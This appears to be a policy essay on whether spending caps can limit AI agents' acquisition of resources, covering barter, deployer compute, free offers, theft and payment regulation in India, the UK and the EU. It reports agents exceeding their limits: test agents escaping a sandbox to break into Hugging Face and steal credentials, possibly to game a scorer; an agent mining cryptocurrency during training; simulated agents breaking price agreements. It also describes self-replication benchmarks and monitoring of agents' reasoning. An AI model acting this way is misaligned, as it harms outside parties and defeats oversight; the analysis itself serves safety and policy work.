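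The documented cases are close to barter, but not quite examples of it. Bengt, another Andon Labs agent, offered to buy employees things from Amazon in exchange for data to train a face-recognition model, according to The Indie Feed's *When AI Agents Run Businesses* (2026). A payment system could count the Amazon order but not the data Bengt received. Luna made consignment deals with local artists, according to its post. In such deals, artists leave their work in a shop and normally get paid only when it sells. The shop gets stock without spending anything, and the artists get a place to sell.

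In simulation, agents have also exchanged promises. In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several models run competing vending machines and may trade with one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one run, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Each agent stood to gain from the others' promises, and none had to pay for them. Such a deal between real companies would break competition law. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a high markup, but that was an ordinary sale for money.

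None of these involves an agent gaining significant resources by barter in the real world. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a swap leaves no payment record for researchers to count. But barter is probably rare so far, because two traders must each want what the other has, and an agent that can pay five cents for a piece of data doesn't need to look for a swap. Barter becomes more attractive when a spending limit stops the agent from paying, so a tight limit could encourage trades that don't count toward it.

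A principal can limit barter by controlling what the agent can give away. An agent without access to the customer database can't trade it for computing power, and one that can't transfer the firm's cloud credits can't swap them. The agent's own work is harder to withhold, because an agent that can't work is useless. But if an agent translates a thousand pages in return for a dataset, somebody pays for the AI model it uses, so a limit on that bill also limits how much work the agent can trade.

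## Resources obtained without payment

An agent with no card, wallet or bank account has, in effect, a spending cap of $0. It can still use its deployer's computers, download free software, accept a gift or log in with a stolen password. None of these actions needs approval from a card issuer or wallet provider, so a spending limit enforced by those companies cannot block them.

Resources obtained without payment add nothing to any counter, so neither better counting nor a lower spending cap can limit them. Better counting can, however, fix the problems of divided spending and debts.

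An agent can get resources without payment from its deployer, from offers open to anyone, from people it persuades, and from systems it uses without permission. For most agents today, the deployer is probably by far the largest source.

### What the deployer already supplies

Suppose a research firm gives an agent a cloud account so that it can start machines for data analysis, at $4 an hour each. The agent starts 50 machines at 6 pm on Friday, and nobody looks until 9 am on Monday. Over those 63 hours the machines cost

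50 × 63 × $4 = $12,600.

When the firm opened its account, perhaps years earlier, it agreed to pay for whatever the account used. The agent bought nothing and only sent commands to start machines. As with other services billed after use, a limit on the firm's card takes effect only when the bill arrives.

A model bill can grow in a less obvious way. Many agents send the model their whole history at every step, so the model reads more text each time. If each step adds t tokens, then over n steps the model reads

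t + 2t + … + nt = t × n(n + 1)/2.

Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model rereads all the earlier steps each time, and the price is $3 per million tokens. Then 100 steps cost about $30 and 200 steps cost about $121, so doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the bill. Summarising old steps lowers the bill, and so do discounts for repeated text. But if the agent starts 40 copies of itself on the same access key and each runs for 200 steps, the firm owes about $4,800.

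An agent can also get data and labour through a staff account. With an employee's login, it may be able to read the customer database, use data subscriptions the firm already pays for, and ask staff for help in the company chat. If an employee spends an afternoon cleaning a dataset for the agent, the firm pays the usual wages and no new charge appears.

The deployer wants most of this use, since an agent can't do much without a computer. But the deployer has to limit how much the agent uses, and for what.

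### Cloud and model budgets

Cloud companies offer spending budgets, but some only send a warning. Bowen Wang, who markets billing services at AWS, distinguishes alerts that spending is near or over budget from "budget actions", which can stop the activity responsible.

An AWS budget action can run automatically or wait for a person's approval, according to *Configuring budget actions*. It can restrict what the account's users are allowed to do, or target particular servers and databases.

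| What the customer sets up | What happens at the threshold | Does the agent's use stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | AWS sends a message | No |
| Action that needs approval | AWS waits for a person | Only after someone approves |
| Automatic change of permissions | The agent loses the right to start machines | New use stops, but machines already running may continue |
| Automatic stop of chosen servers | Those servers stop | Yes, unless another program replaces them |

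The exception in the last row is common because many customers use auto scaling, in which a program keeps a set number of servers running and replaces any that stop. AWS warns that stopping one of these servers is ineffective unless a second action removes the permission to launch a replacement.

Even an automatic action may come late, because AWS's cost data lags behind the machines' use. An answer in the AWS customer forum thread *charges exceed budget notifications by multiples* relays the company's warning that costs can pass the threshold before AWS sends the notice. The firm's 50 machines cost $200 an hour in total, so if the cost data were ten hours old, the bill would be $2,000 over the threshold before the action began.

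A quota avoids the delay because it limits the number of machines instead of the amount spent. If the firm allows the agent at most four machines at $4 an hour each, the cloud refuses a fifth immediately, and the agent can't use more than $384 of computing in a day. The firm also has to restrict the types of machine, since four of the most expensive ones could cost far more.

Limits on model usage also need checking, because a provider might refuse the next call when the limit is reached or might only send an email. The name of the setting doesn't always make clear which. A deployer can find out by setting a $1 limit on a test account and continuing past it. Routing every call through the deployer's own program gives firmer control. The program holds the provider's access key and reserves each call's maximum cost before sending it.

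### What is free to anyone

An agent can use public datasets, open-source software and free trials of online services without paying. The most valuable free resource may be another AI model. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers a program needs to run the model. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the best open models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025.

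A model that is free to download still needs a computer to run on. If it needs eight graphics processors that rent for $4 an hour each, running it costs $32 an hour, and an agent with a $100 daily limit could run it for just over three hours a day. The limit therefore restricts use of the free model if the agent has to rent the processors, but not if its deployer has already supplied them.

Free trials are small because sellers want customers to start paying, but they add up for anyone who can open many accounts. If a service gives each new customer 20 free hours of computing, 50 accounts provide 1,000 hours. Sellers often ask for a phone number, a card or proof of identity to prevent this, so how much an agent can get for free depends partly on whether it can pass these checks.

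### What persuaded people give

An agent might persuade someone by email to donate money, share a login, lend a server or do some work. The spending cap applies only to payments the agent makes, so donated money doesn't count against it until the agent spends it, and donated computing time may never count against it.

Gifts of computing can be large, at least between organisations that trust each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the non-profit, which evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI for an investigation this summer. A payment cap on METR's own account would have recorded none of that. But METR is a known organisation and OpenAI had invited it, so a stranger's agent would be much less likely to receive free credits.

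Most evidence on AI persuasion concerns opinions. AISI measured people's attitudes on political issues before and after they talked with a language model. Larger models shifted attitudes more, and training a model to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. Changing a person's view of a tax policy is much easier than persuading them to hand over a password or $500, so these results don't show how much an agent could raise.

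Agents have also acted towards outsiders without being told to. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber test that gave agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some of the agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Such action falls well short of persuading people to hand something over, but a deployer can't assume that an agent with internet access will contact only the people its task requires.

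An agent could also try persuading other agents, as the reporters did with the shop agent in Project Vend.

### The entry into Hugging Face

The best-documented case of agents taking resources began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested its models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the agents on machines that were supposed to have no internet access, and turned off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Some agents got out through a shared internal service. Between 11 and 13 July they entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

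According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of the production "workers" that process Hugging Face's datasets. They collected passwords and keys, read some private data, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained administrator-level access to one group of servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents they were, states that the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

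The agents also gained labour. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. That agent paid no one for the work, which ran on computers OpenAI was already paying for.

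OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes no purchase, so even a $0 spending cap would not have blocked any step. Some of the logins were already exposed on the public internet, including 14 that an agent found in a public dataset.

The two investigations differ on the motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. On either account, the agents sought access to Hugging Face because it seemed useful for passing a test, which fits a modest form of the instrumental convergence argument. Neither account suggests that they wanted to own anything. The episode is weak evidence of a general drive to accumulate resources, because the agents had a specific reason to think that Hugging Face held relevant material.

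Blocked tasks seem to have played a large part. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. A tight spending cap can also block tasks, and it is not yet known whether agents respond to a declined card as these agents did to tasks they couldn't solve.

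Ordinary deployments differ from this test. OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent and never intended to release it. In a later experiment, the company found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in that result. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk if a company runs tens of thousands of agents.

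### Cryptocurrency mining during training

In a smaller case, an Alibaba-affiliated team was training an agent called ROME with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations for a blockchain in return for new coins.

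The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several training runs and coincided with episodes in which the agent ran code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions itself, though nobody had asked it to mine and its tasks didn't require it. The agent had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

The agent gained computing power by diverting graphics processors from training to mining, which raised the team's operating costs. The paper gives no figure for the coins or the extra cost, and it mentions no purchase. A payment cap could not have stopped the mining, because mined coins are incoming money. A cap could have applied only if the agent had later tried to spend the coins from a wallet that somebody else controlled.

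Cryptocurrency mining is a troubling example because it turns a resource the deployer supplies into money. It would not have violated a $0 spending cap or a cloud quota, since the agent used processors it already had. The firewall detected the mining by monitoring where the machines sent traffic.

The account is brief, though, and nobody outside the team has published a check of the logs. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training. They report no experiment to test whether the agent was pursuing money or repeating a pattern from its training data. The difference doesn't change the firm's loss, but it matters a good deal for predicting what the next agent will do.

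### What RepliBench measures

Incidents show only what some agents did once, under particular conditions. AISI built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to test whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves to other computers when asked. To do this, a model would need to obtain its own weights and computing power, start running on the new computers, and keep its access to them. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

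AISI has tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at running copies and keeping access to the machines. These results are more than a year old, and newer models would probably score higher.

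The tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and a real attempt would require several steps in a row without anyone noticing. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance at each of four steps and the chances are independent. It completes all four with probability

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13,

or about one time in eight. If it can start again after each failure, five attempts give it about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real services make repeated attempts harder by closing suspicious accounts, so the true figure depends heavily on how often the agent gets caught. In AISI's results the steps also differ in difficulty, and the hardest one does most to limit the whole chain.

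RepliBench measures ability, and the models attempted these tasks because AISI asked them to. AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously when it published the results. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, broke in without being asked. They also obtained and used access to real servers, which is close to what the 2025 models found difficult. But hundreds of them worked together with reduced safeguards, and they were pursuing a test score, so the incident isn't directly comparable to a RepliBench result.

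A spending cap would affect only part of this benchmark. It could stop an agent from buying computing power with its principal's money, but not from passing an identity check, which would let it open accounts with their own limits or claim free trials.

### What money is still needed for

A spending cap is still useful because many resources are hard to get without paying. A company that rents out thousands of graphics processors wants a contract and a deposit, and no free trial offers nearly that many. Contractors expect to be paid, and electricity companies cut off customers who don't pay. An agent restricted to free offers can still grow, but slowly, and it has to work to find and combine small amounts.

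Stolen resources are also less dependable than purchased ones. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials during its response, and OpenAI shut down the models involved within days of recognising the connection. An agent that had lawfully rented the same computing power could have kept it for as long as it paid.

Payments leave records that are easy to read. A card statement shows the amount, date and seller, and a bookkeeper can check a month of it quickly. If a cap forces an agent to ask before buying more, the principal also gets a clear record of what it requested. By contrast, METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the Hugging Face agents did. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis.

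A spending cap makes lawful growth harder, which could substantially restrain an agent that stays within the law. Its effect on other agents is less predictable because, as with barter, a tight cap could make theft or begging relatively more attractive.

### The other limits an agent needs

Limits on access, computing and network connections apply where a cap can't, though each misses something.

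| Source of the resource | Limit that applies | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer's computers and models | Quotas on machines, running hours and tokens | Misuse within the quota, such as mining |
| The deployer's accounts | A separate login for the agent, with few permissions and an expiry date | Misuse of anything the agent may read |
| Free offers | A list of approved websites, and no right to open accounts | Free offers on approved sites |
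| Persuaded people | Human approval for messages to new recipients | Requests to people the agent already writes to |
| Other people's systems | Isolation from the internet, with monitoring | Unknown flaws in the isolating software |

OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw of the kind in the last row, and OpenAI responded by adding more layers of protection. It now runs high-risk code inside virtual machines, which separate a program from the computer underneath, and places two independent sets of network controls around them. It restricts outgoing connections to approved destinations and is trying to close indirect routes through shared services. It has also added safeguards meant to keep programs from altering their own network boundaries.

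These restrictions make it harder for an agent to do business. A shopping agent needs to visit online shops, and one that finds suppliers by email has to write to strangers. The deployer could give such an agent a wide choice of websites but little computing power and no access to sensitive accounts. An agent that analyses private data could have plenty of computing power but no internet connection. An agent that needs broad web access, plenty of computing power and sensitive accounts or data is hard to restrict, and it may be safer to divide its work between two agents that can't share logins.

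Monitoring helps with misuse that stays within the limits if someone acts on what it finds. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents in the same evaluation. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also has a second model read the agents' reasoning for signs of trouble. The company estimates that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

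## Making deployers accept a limit

Some deployers will not want a spending limit. Suppose a company runs an agent that resells goods and earns five cents on every dollar it spends. A $10,000 daily limit reduces the company's profit whenever the agent could have bought more stock, so the company raises the limit to $10 million. If its card issuer objects, the company can switch to another, or move its money into a stablecoin wallet and hold the keys itself.

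A government that wanted to limit this agent would need someone other than the deployer to enforce the limit. The argument for giving that job to payment firms has four premises:

1. Agents need to make payments to get the resources that matter.
2. Those payments pass through a small number of regulated firms.
3. Those firms can recognise a payment made by an agent.
4. The law can oblige them to refuse payments above a limit.

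Agents need payments mainly for large, lawful purchases, since they can get other resources from their deployer, by trading or by stealing. Even then, someone else may pay. If an agent orders graphics processors through the company's cloud account and the accounts department pays the invoice by bank transfer, the bank sees an ordinary payment by a person.

### Regulated firms and self-custody

In India, a large share of payments passes through one system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), run by the National Payments Corporation of India. UPI handled 24.51 billion payments in August 2026, and two apps, Google Pay and PhonePe, account for about three-quarters of its monthly volume, according to Republic World's *Government Reportedly Plans to Introduce Agentic AI-Powered Payments on UPI*. A limit built into UPI would apply whichever app the deployer chose.

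The UK has many more firms to supervise. Besides the banks, nearly 1,200 firms are authorised or registered to provide payment services or electronic money, according to *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (2026), a consultation by HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry. That makes supervision harder, but a rule that covers them all still removes the reason to switch. The resale company would leave a firm that was alone in capping agents at $10,000 a day. It would gain nothing by moving to another firm in the country if they all had to impose the same cap.

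Self-custody is a more serious gap, because the owner can sign a transaction and send it to the blockchain without going through a firm. HM Treasury notes that UK law doesn't yet regulate stablecoins for payment transactions. It plans to extend the payment rules to coins issued in the UK, and perhaps later to those from countries whose rules it recognises. Transfers of other overseas coins would stay outside the payment rules, although firms that deal in them would come under separate cryptoasset rules.

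A government could still act at the points where a self-custodied wallet meets the rest of the economy:

- An exchange could limit how much bank money a company turns into stablecoins. This would miss any stablecoins the agent earned by selling things.
- A stablecoin's issuer can often freeze an address. But a freeze stops every payment, not just those above a limit, and the owner can spread money across many addresses beforehand.
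- Sellers could have to refuse large payments from unidentified wallets. There are far fewer large cloud companies than wallets, so this may be the most practical of the three for computing power.

India's central bank already makes acquirers, the firms that process payments for merchants, responsible for ensuring that those merchants follow its rules on recurring charges.

So far, few agents seem to make much use of stablecoins to avoid spending limits. The x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted were worth little in total, and many of the buyers may have used a wallet provider. But a strict cap on cards and bank accounts would give deployers and sellers a new reason to use stablecoins.

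### Telling an agent from its owner

Payment firms can recognise an agent that identifies itself, as OpenAI's agents do with Visa's tokens. India plans a national version. Under NPCI's proposed Unified Agent Protocol, firms would register and verify agents, and a central repository would hold information about them (Kawale, 2026, *India may allow agentic AI-led UPI transactions under new NPCI protocol*).

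The checkout from Cashfree, an Indian payments company, offers agents a fixed set of actions, such as reading the order amount or listing payment methods. Its co-founder told the trade site CIOL (*Cashfree Brings WebMCP To Checkout As AI Agent Payments Go Live*) that the system can record these actions as an agent's, so merchants can tell an agent's payments from a customer's own. An agent might leave no such record if it ignored these actions and filled in the form as a person would.

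All these systems rely on deployers to cooperate, and a cap would discourage them from doing so. If registered agents could spend $500 a day and everyone else could spend freely, the resale company would leave its agent unregistered and give it an ordinary card number. The law firm Freshfields (2026) lists verifying an agent's legitimacy among the problems payment firms have yet to solve.

A rule can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting payments that no person has approved, whoever or whatever made them. The deployer then gains nothing by disguising the agent. UK and EU law already requires strong customer authentication when a user starts an electronic payment, which means two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Small payments can be exempt.

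The deployer can still supply the approvals. An employee could approve 200 purchases a day without reading them, or forward each one-time code to the agent. The rule would then cost the company some wages but would not cap its spending.

### Limits that payment law already contains

Governments can make payment firms refuse payments. The Reserve Bank of India's *Digital Payments* (2026), a set of directions under a 2007 law, took effect when it was issued on 21 April and binds every firm that processes recurring payments by card, UPI or prepaid account. The UK lets firms hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect certain kinds of fraud. Existing limits are useful precedents, but they mostly serve a different purpose.

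In India, a merchant collecting recurring payments can take up to ₹15,000 (about $158) per payment without fresh authentication, or ₹1,00,000 (about $1,050) for insurance premiums, mutual funds and credit card bills. The customer has to authenticate the first payment and any payment above the limit. The customer also gets at least 24 hours' notice of each later payment and can opt out of it. If the amount varies, the customer can set a lower maximum.

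The Reserve Bank of India sets no limit on the total, so a merchant with a valid mandate could take ₹15,000 many times, subject to the required notices. The directions also exempt these payments from any other limits the customer has set, so someone who capped a card at ₹5,000 for an agent could not rely on that cap to block a ₹12,000 subscription charge.

**Delegated payments in India.** UPI Circle lets an account owner authorise someone else, the secondary user, to pay from the owner's account. The secondary user can spend at most ₹5,000 at a time and ₹15,000 a month without the owner approving each payment, according to NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024). NPCI says the owner can set a lower monthly maximum but not a higher one.

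This is the closest precedent for a mandatory cap on an agent, because it binds even an owner who wants to delegate more. If an agent were a secondary user, it could spend about $158 a month. An owner can have five secondary users, so five agents could spend ₹75,000 (about $790) a month. A secondary user can't accept money from a second owner, so one agent couldn't combine several allowances. The limit is weaker over long periods, however. Outlook Money reported that a delegation in the payment app BHIM can last up to five years, long enough for one secondary user to spend ₹9,00,000 (about $9,500).

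The EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets a payment provider skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, provided that the payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments, the figures are €50, €150 and five. These counters reset when the payer authenticates rather than daily, so an agent can keep paying all day if the payer authenticates often enough.

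A provider with little fraud can exempt larger online payments, up to €500 for cards if its fraud rate is no higher than 0.01%. Companies can also be exempt if they use payment processes that are closed to consumers and that the authorities accept as equally safe. A large company's agents might therefore face none of these limits. The EU has provisionally agreed on new payment laws, so the thresholds may change.

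In the UK, variable recurring payments let a customer authorise a firm to take varying amounts from a bank account under a single consent. The Open Banking Standard requires each consent to set a maximum for a single payment and at least one for a period, such as a month. The bank must reject a payment that would exceed any of these limits. The customer has to agree to some limit, but it can be very high, and in practice the firm usually proposes it. The industry is starting with low-risk uses such as utility bills and has only laid the foundations for online shopping, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Regulatory Priorities* (2026).

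| Limit | Who sets the number | Who normally bears the loss if an unauthorised payment exceeds it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, recurring | The central bank; the customer can set less for varying amounts | The card issuer or bank, if the customer reports it promptly | Preventing fraud and unwanted charges |
| India, delegated | NPCI; the account owner can set less | Probably the bank, since the owner authorised only the lower amount | Supervising the secondary user |
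| EU, small payments | EU law | The payment provider, unless the payer acted fraudulently | Preventing fraud |
| UK, variable recurring | The customer | The bank, which can claim from the firm at fault | Keeping payments within the customer's consent |

The law doesn't stop account owners from spending as much of their own money as they like in any of these cases. India's delegation limit restricts the person making the payment, but the account owner can still approve a larger payment. Using these rules to restrict what a company willingly acquires through its agents would be new, even if the technical work were familiar.

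### The UK's contactless limits

The UK has recently moved from a fixed limit to one that each bank chooses. In March 2025, when the FCA first asked whether to change the rule, it explained that customers could make contactless payments of up to £100 each without further authentication, up to a running total of £300 or five payments in a row. Since 19 March 2026, banks and payment providers with strong fraud controls have been able to set their own limits. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* reports that the change covers both the single-payment limit and the running total.

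Among members of the public who responded to the consultation, 84% opposed the change, up from 78% the previous time, according to Financial Institutions News (2025). They expected higher limits and more fraud. The regulator replied that most firms would probably keep their limits, and UK Finance, the banks' trade body, told customers that most would see no immediate change. That offers some reassurance for now, but it is a weak argument for removing a limit, because the risk returns as soon as firms raise or drop their own.

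Liability is the stronger safeguard. According to the FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*, firms must still reimburse customers for unauthorised fraud, so a bank that sets its limit too high pays for some of the resulting losses. The regulator can also monitor the results. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, explains that under its guidance the FCA treats a significant rise in fraud as a sign that a firm may no longer qualify. The guidance also suggests that firms let customers choose their own limits.

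This safeguard doesn't apply when an agent buys computing power with its owner's consent. Nobody has committed fraud, so the bank owes no refund, and it earns a fee on the sale. Although a bank has good reason to set a sensible limit on stolen cards, it therefore has almost no reason to restrain a profitable customer's agent. A government that wanted such restraint would have to set the limit itself or make the bank pay for some harm that it doesn't pay for today.

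### What regulators have said about agents

None of the statements on agent payments from Indian, British and EU authorities described here requires a spending cap. They deal mostly with authentication, consent and who pays for mistakes.

India has come closest to building limits into a national system. Reuters' sources expected the new protocol to offer spending limits, audit trails and identity checks. They also expected it to draw on UPI Circle and on Reserve Pay, which sets aside up to ₹10,000 for up to 90 days to cover several later charges. The amount and period might both change for agents.

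NPCI planned to launch the protocol in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, but told the industry the evening before that the launch was postponed. The Reserve Bank of India had not cleared the protocol, and the concerns included user protection and liability when agents go wrong, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026). The sources expected the work to take a few months. By late autumn, NPCI had published no spending limits for agents, according to *The Autopilot Paradox*, an opinion piece in Rising Kashmir.

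British authorities mostly want to make agent payments easier. In March the FCA said it would consider whether regulation needed to change to support them. In its July consultation, the Treasury calls them a chance for the UK to lead the world and asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need updating, but it does not propose a spending cap. It has committed to replacing the detailed authentication rules with ones based on outcomes, because the existing rules reduced fraud but made paying more cumbersome. The Treasury's response to the consultation was due in the last quarter of 2026, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*.

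In a review for the FCA, Sheldon Mills calls for closer supervision. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that he recommended an "agentic supervisory model" and that the findings should lead the regulator to review which activities it covers. The UK's competition authority has confirmed that existing consumer law applies to agents' transactions. This helps a customer whose agent was misled but doesn't limit what the agent spends.

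In early 2026, EU officials were still hearing about the subject from companies. ESMA's *EFIF SoCs meeting February 2026* (2026), the EU securities regulator's record of a meeting of EU innovation officials, describes a presentation by Stripe on agents that shop. Stripe raised authentication, fraud and the allocation of liability as possible policy issues, though these were the company's points and not a regulator's position.

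### Choosing the number

A legislature that did want a cap would have to decide how large it should be, or who should decide. A single number fixed by law is the easiest to enforce, and it stops firms from attracting customers by offering a higher limit. But the same number won't suit every agent. A limit of $500 a day is far more than a family's shopping agent needs, but it leaves a factory's purchasing agent hardly able to work. Inflation also makes the limit tighter each year, while falling AI prices make it looser for an agent that spends mainly on AI.

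Users know better than others how much their agents need to spend. Kawale (2026) reports in *From loan calls to checkout, fintechs put AI at the core* that Cashfree launched a prepaid wallet for agents on 24 November 2026, in which the user loads money and sets a budget and rules. Agents can pay only billers and merchants that Cashfree has verified, according to CIOL's *Cashfree Launches Wallet for AI Payments*. Setting their own budget suits someone who fears that an agent will pay the electricity bill twice, but the resale company would set its budget at $10 million.

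Scaling the limit to the task leaves less money unused. An agent renewing a $240 subscription might get $250 that it can spend only with that vendor and only until Friday. *When AI starts spending, India needs a new grammar of consent*, by the policy analyst Sakhuja, proposes similar limits on each payment and on the total, tied to a purpose, a period and a type of merchant. For example, an agent could be allowed to spend ₹3,000 (about $32) a week on household goods. Sakhuja wants payment regulation to make such limits enforceable, but the user would still choose them. If the limits were mandatory, an outsider would have to judge what each task ought to cost, and a task such as building a data centre would justify an enormous limit.

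UPI Circle combines two of these methods by letting the owner choose a limit below a ceiling that NPCI has fixed. This seems the most practical design for a mandatory cap. Most people would choose a limit well below the ceiling, so the ceiling could be fairly high, and it alone would need enforcing against a reluctant deployer.

### A limit that rises with the agent's record

The limit could also start low and rise as an agent builds up a good record. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) describes a detailed version of this. It is an individual Internet-Draft dated 26 August 2026. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is a "work in progress", not a standard, and it expires on 27 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The label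 "Standards Track" on its first page refers to the status its author hopes it will get.

A central "trust authority" would give each agent a score from 0 to 100. The score would be the average of five ratings, for verified code, successful payments, consistent behaviour, time in use and absence of anomalies, adjusted for recent conduct. A successful payment would add half a point, and an attempt to exceed the limit would subtract two.

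| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | Highest level |

A new agent with fully verified code and no anomalies, but zero on everything else, would score (100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 100) ÷ 5 = 40. That score is enough for L2, but the agent would first have to spend seven days at L1.

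The waiting times add up to 51 days, after which a patient fraudster could be allowed $200,000 a day. The last promotion multiplies the daily limit by 40, which gives a fraudster a strong reason to wait. Sharif acknowledges that someone could reach the top level this way and relies on the L4 limit, extra auditing and checks for sudden large payments. To stop a developer from creating 100 agents with $50 each, the trust authority would also limit the developer's total, although the rule includes no amount.

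Honest agents could also have trouble. Three payments within an hour that each exceed 85% of the agent's limit count as "probing" and trigger an immediate block. An L2 agent that booked a $90 hotel room for each of three colleagues within an hour would be blocked. An agent also loses 30 points after 90 days without activity. The architecture firm's agent, which renews one subscription a year, might fall from 65 points to 35 just before it had to pay $240, which would cut its limit from $1,000 to $10. The agent regains the points when it becomes active again, but it may need to make a smaller payment first.

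Enforcement would depend on the online shops and platforms that take the agent's orders. Sharif keeps the trust authority out of the payment process so that a fault in the authority can't stop payments. Platforms look up the agent's score beforehand and decide whether to proceed. If the authority is offline, they should refuse new agents but can rely on stored scores for known ones. A stored score doesn't include what an agent has just spent elsewhere. A platform that wanted the sale could skip the lookup unless the law required it.

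The proposal does not include a trial. A good record of small payments is also better evidence that an agent is not committing fraud than that it should control a lot of money. The resale company's agent would probably reach L4 in two months because it pays every supplier on time.

### What a mandatory cap would cost

Any cap low enough to restrain some agents will block some useful purchases. India's payment system has already faced this problem with human users. In September 2025, NPCI raised the UPI limit to ₹5 lakh (about $5,300) per payment in certain categories, while payments between individuals stayed at ₹1 lakh, according to Outlook Money's *NPCI Changes UPI Transaction Limits For Key Categories From September 15, 2025*. The higher limit for insurance premiums in the recurring payment rules is a similar exception. Each exception makes the limit easier to accept, but also gives people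 a reason to have a purchase counted in a category with a higher limit.

Requiring approval above a threshold does less damage than an absolute ceiling, because a factory manager can approve an $80,000 steel order in a minute. But the resale company can approve its agent's orders just as quickly. A ceiling would stop both. A regulator would have to be fairly confident that large purchases by agents were dangerous before blocking orders like the factory's, and agents buy so little today that there is hardly any evidence to judge by.

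A strict cap could also drive away the deployers it was meant to limit. A family has little reason to learn how to manage a private key to raise its grocery limit, but a company that expects to earn millions has a strong one. If the most ambitious deployers moved to self-custody or to a country without the cap, the regulator would lose the payment records it has now, and their agents would face no limit.

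Enforcement would also require knowing more about what people buy. One of Kawale's sources said NPCI would hold logs of agents' payments but would not see the goods. Those logs are enough to enforce a limit on money, but a cap meant to limit the resources agents acquire would need either a low limit on all spending or a record of each purchase.

Sharif's proposal would make some of this information public. Anyone with an agent's identifier could look up its score, spending limits, number of transactions and success rate without logging in. A rival could check the resale company's agent every morning and work out how many orders it had placed the day before.
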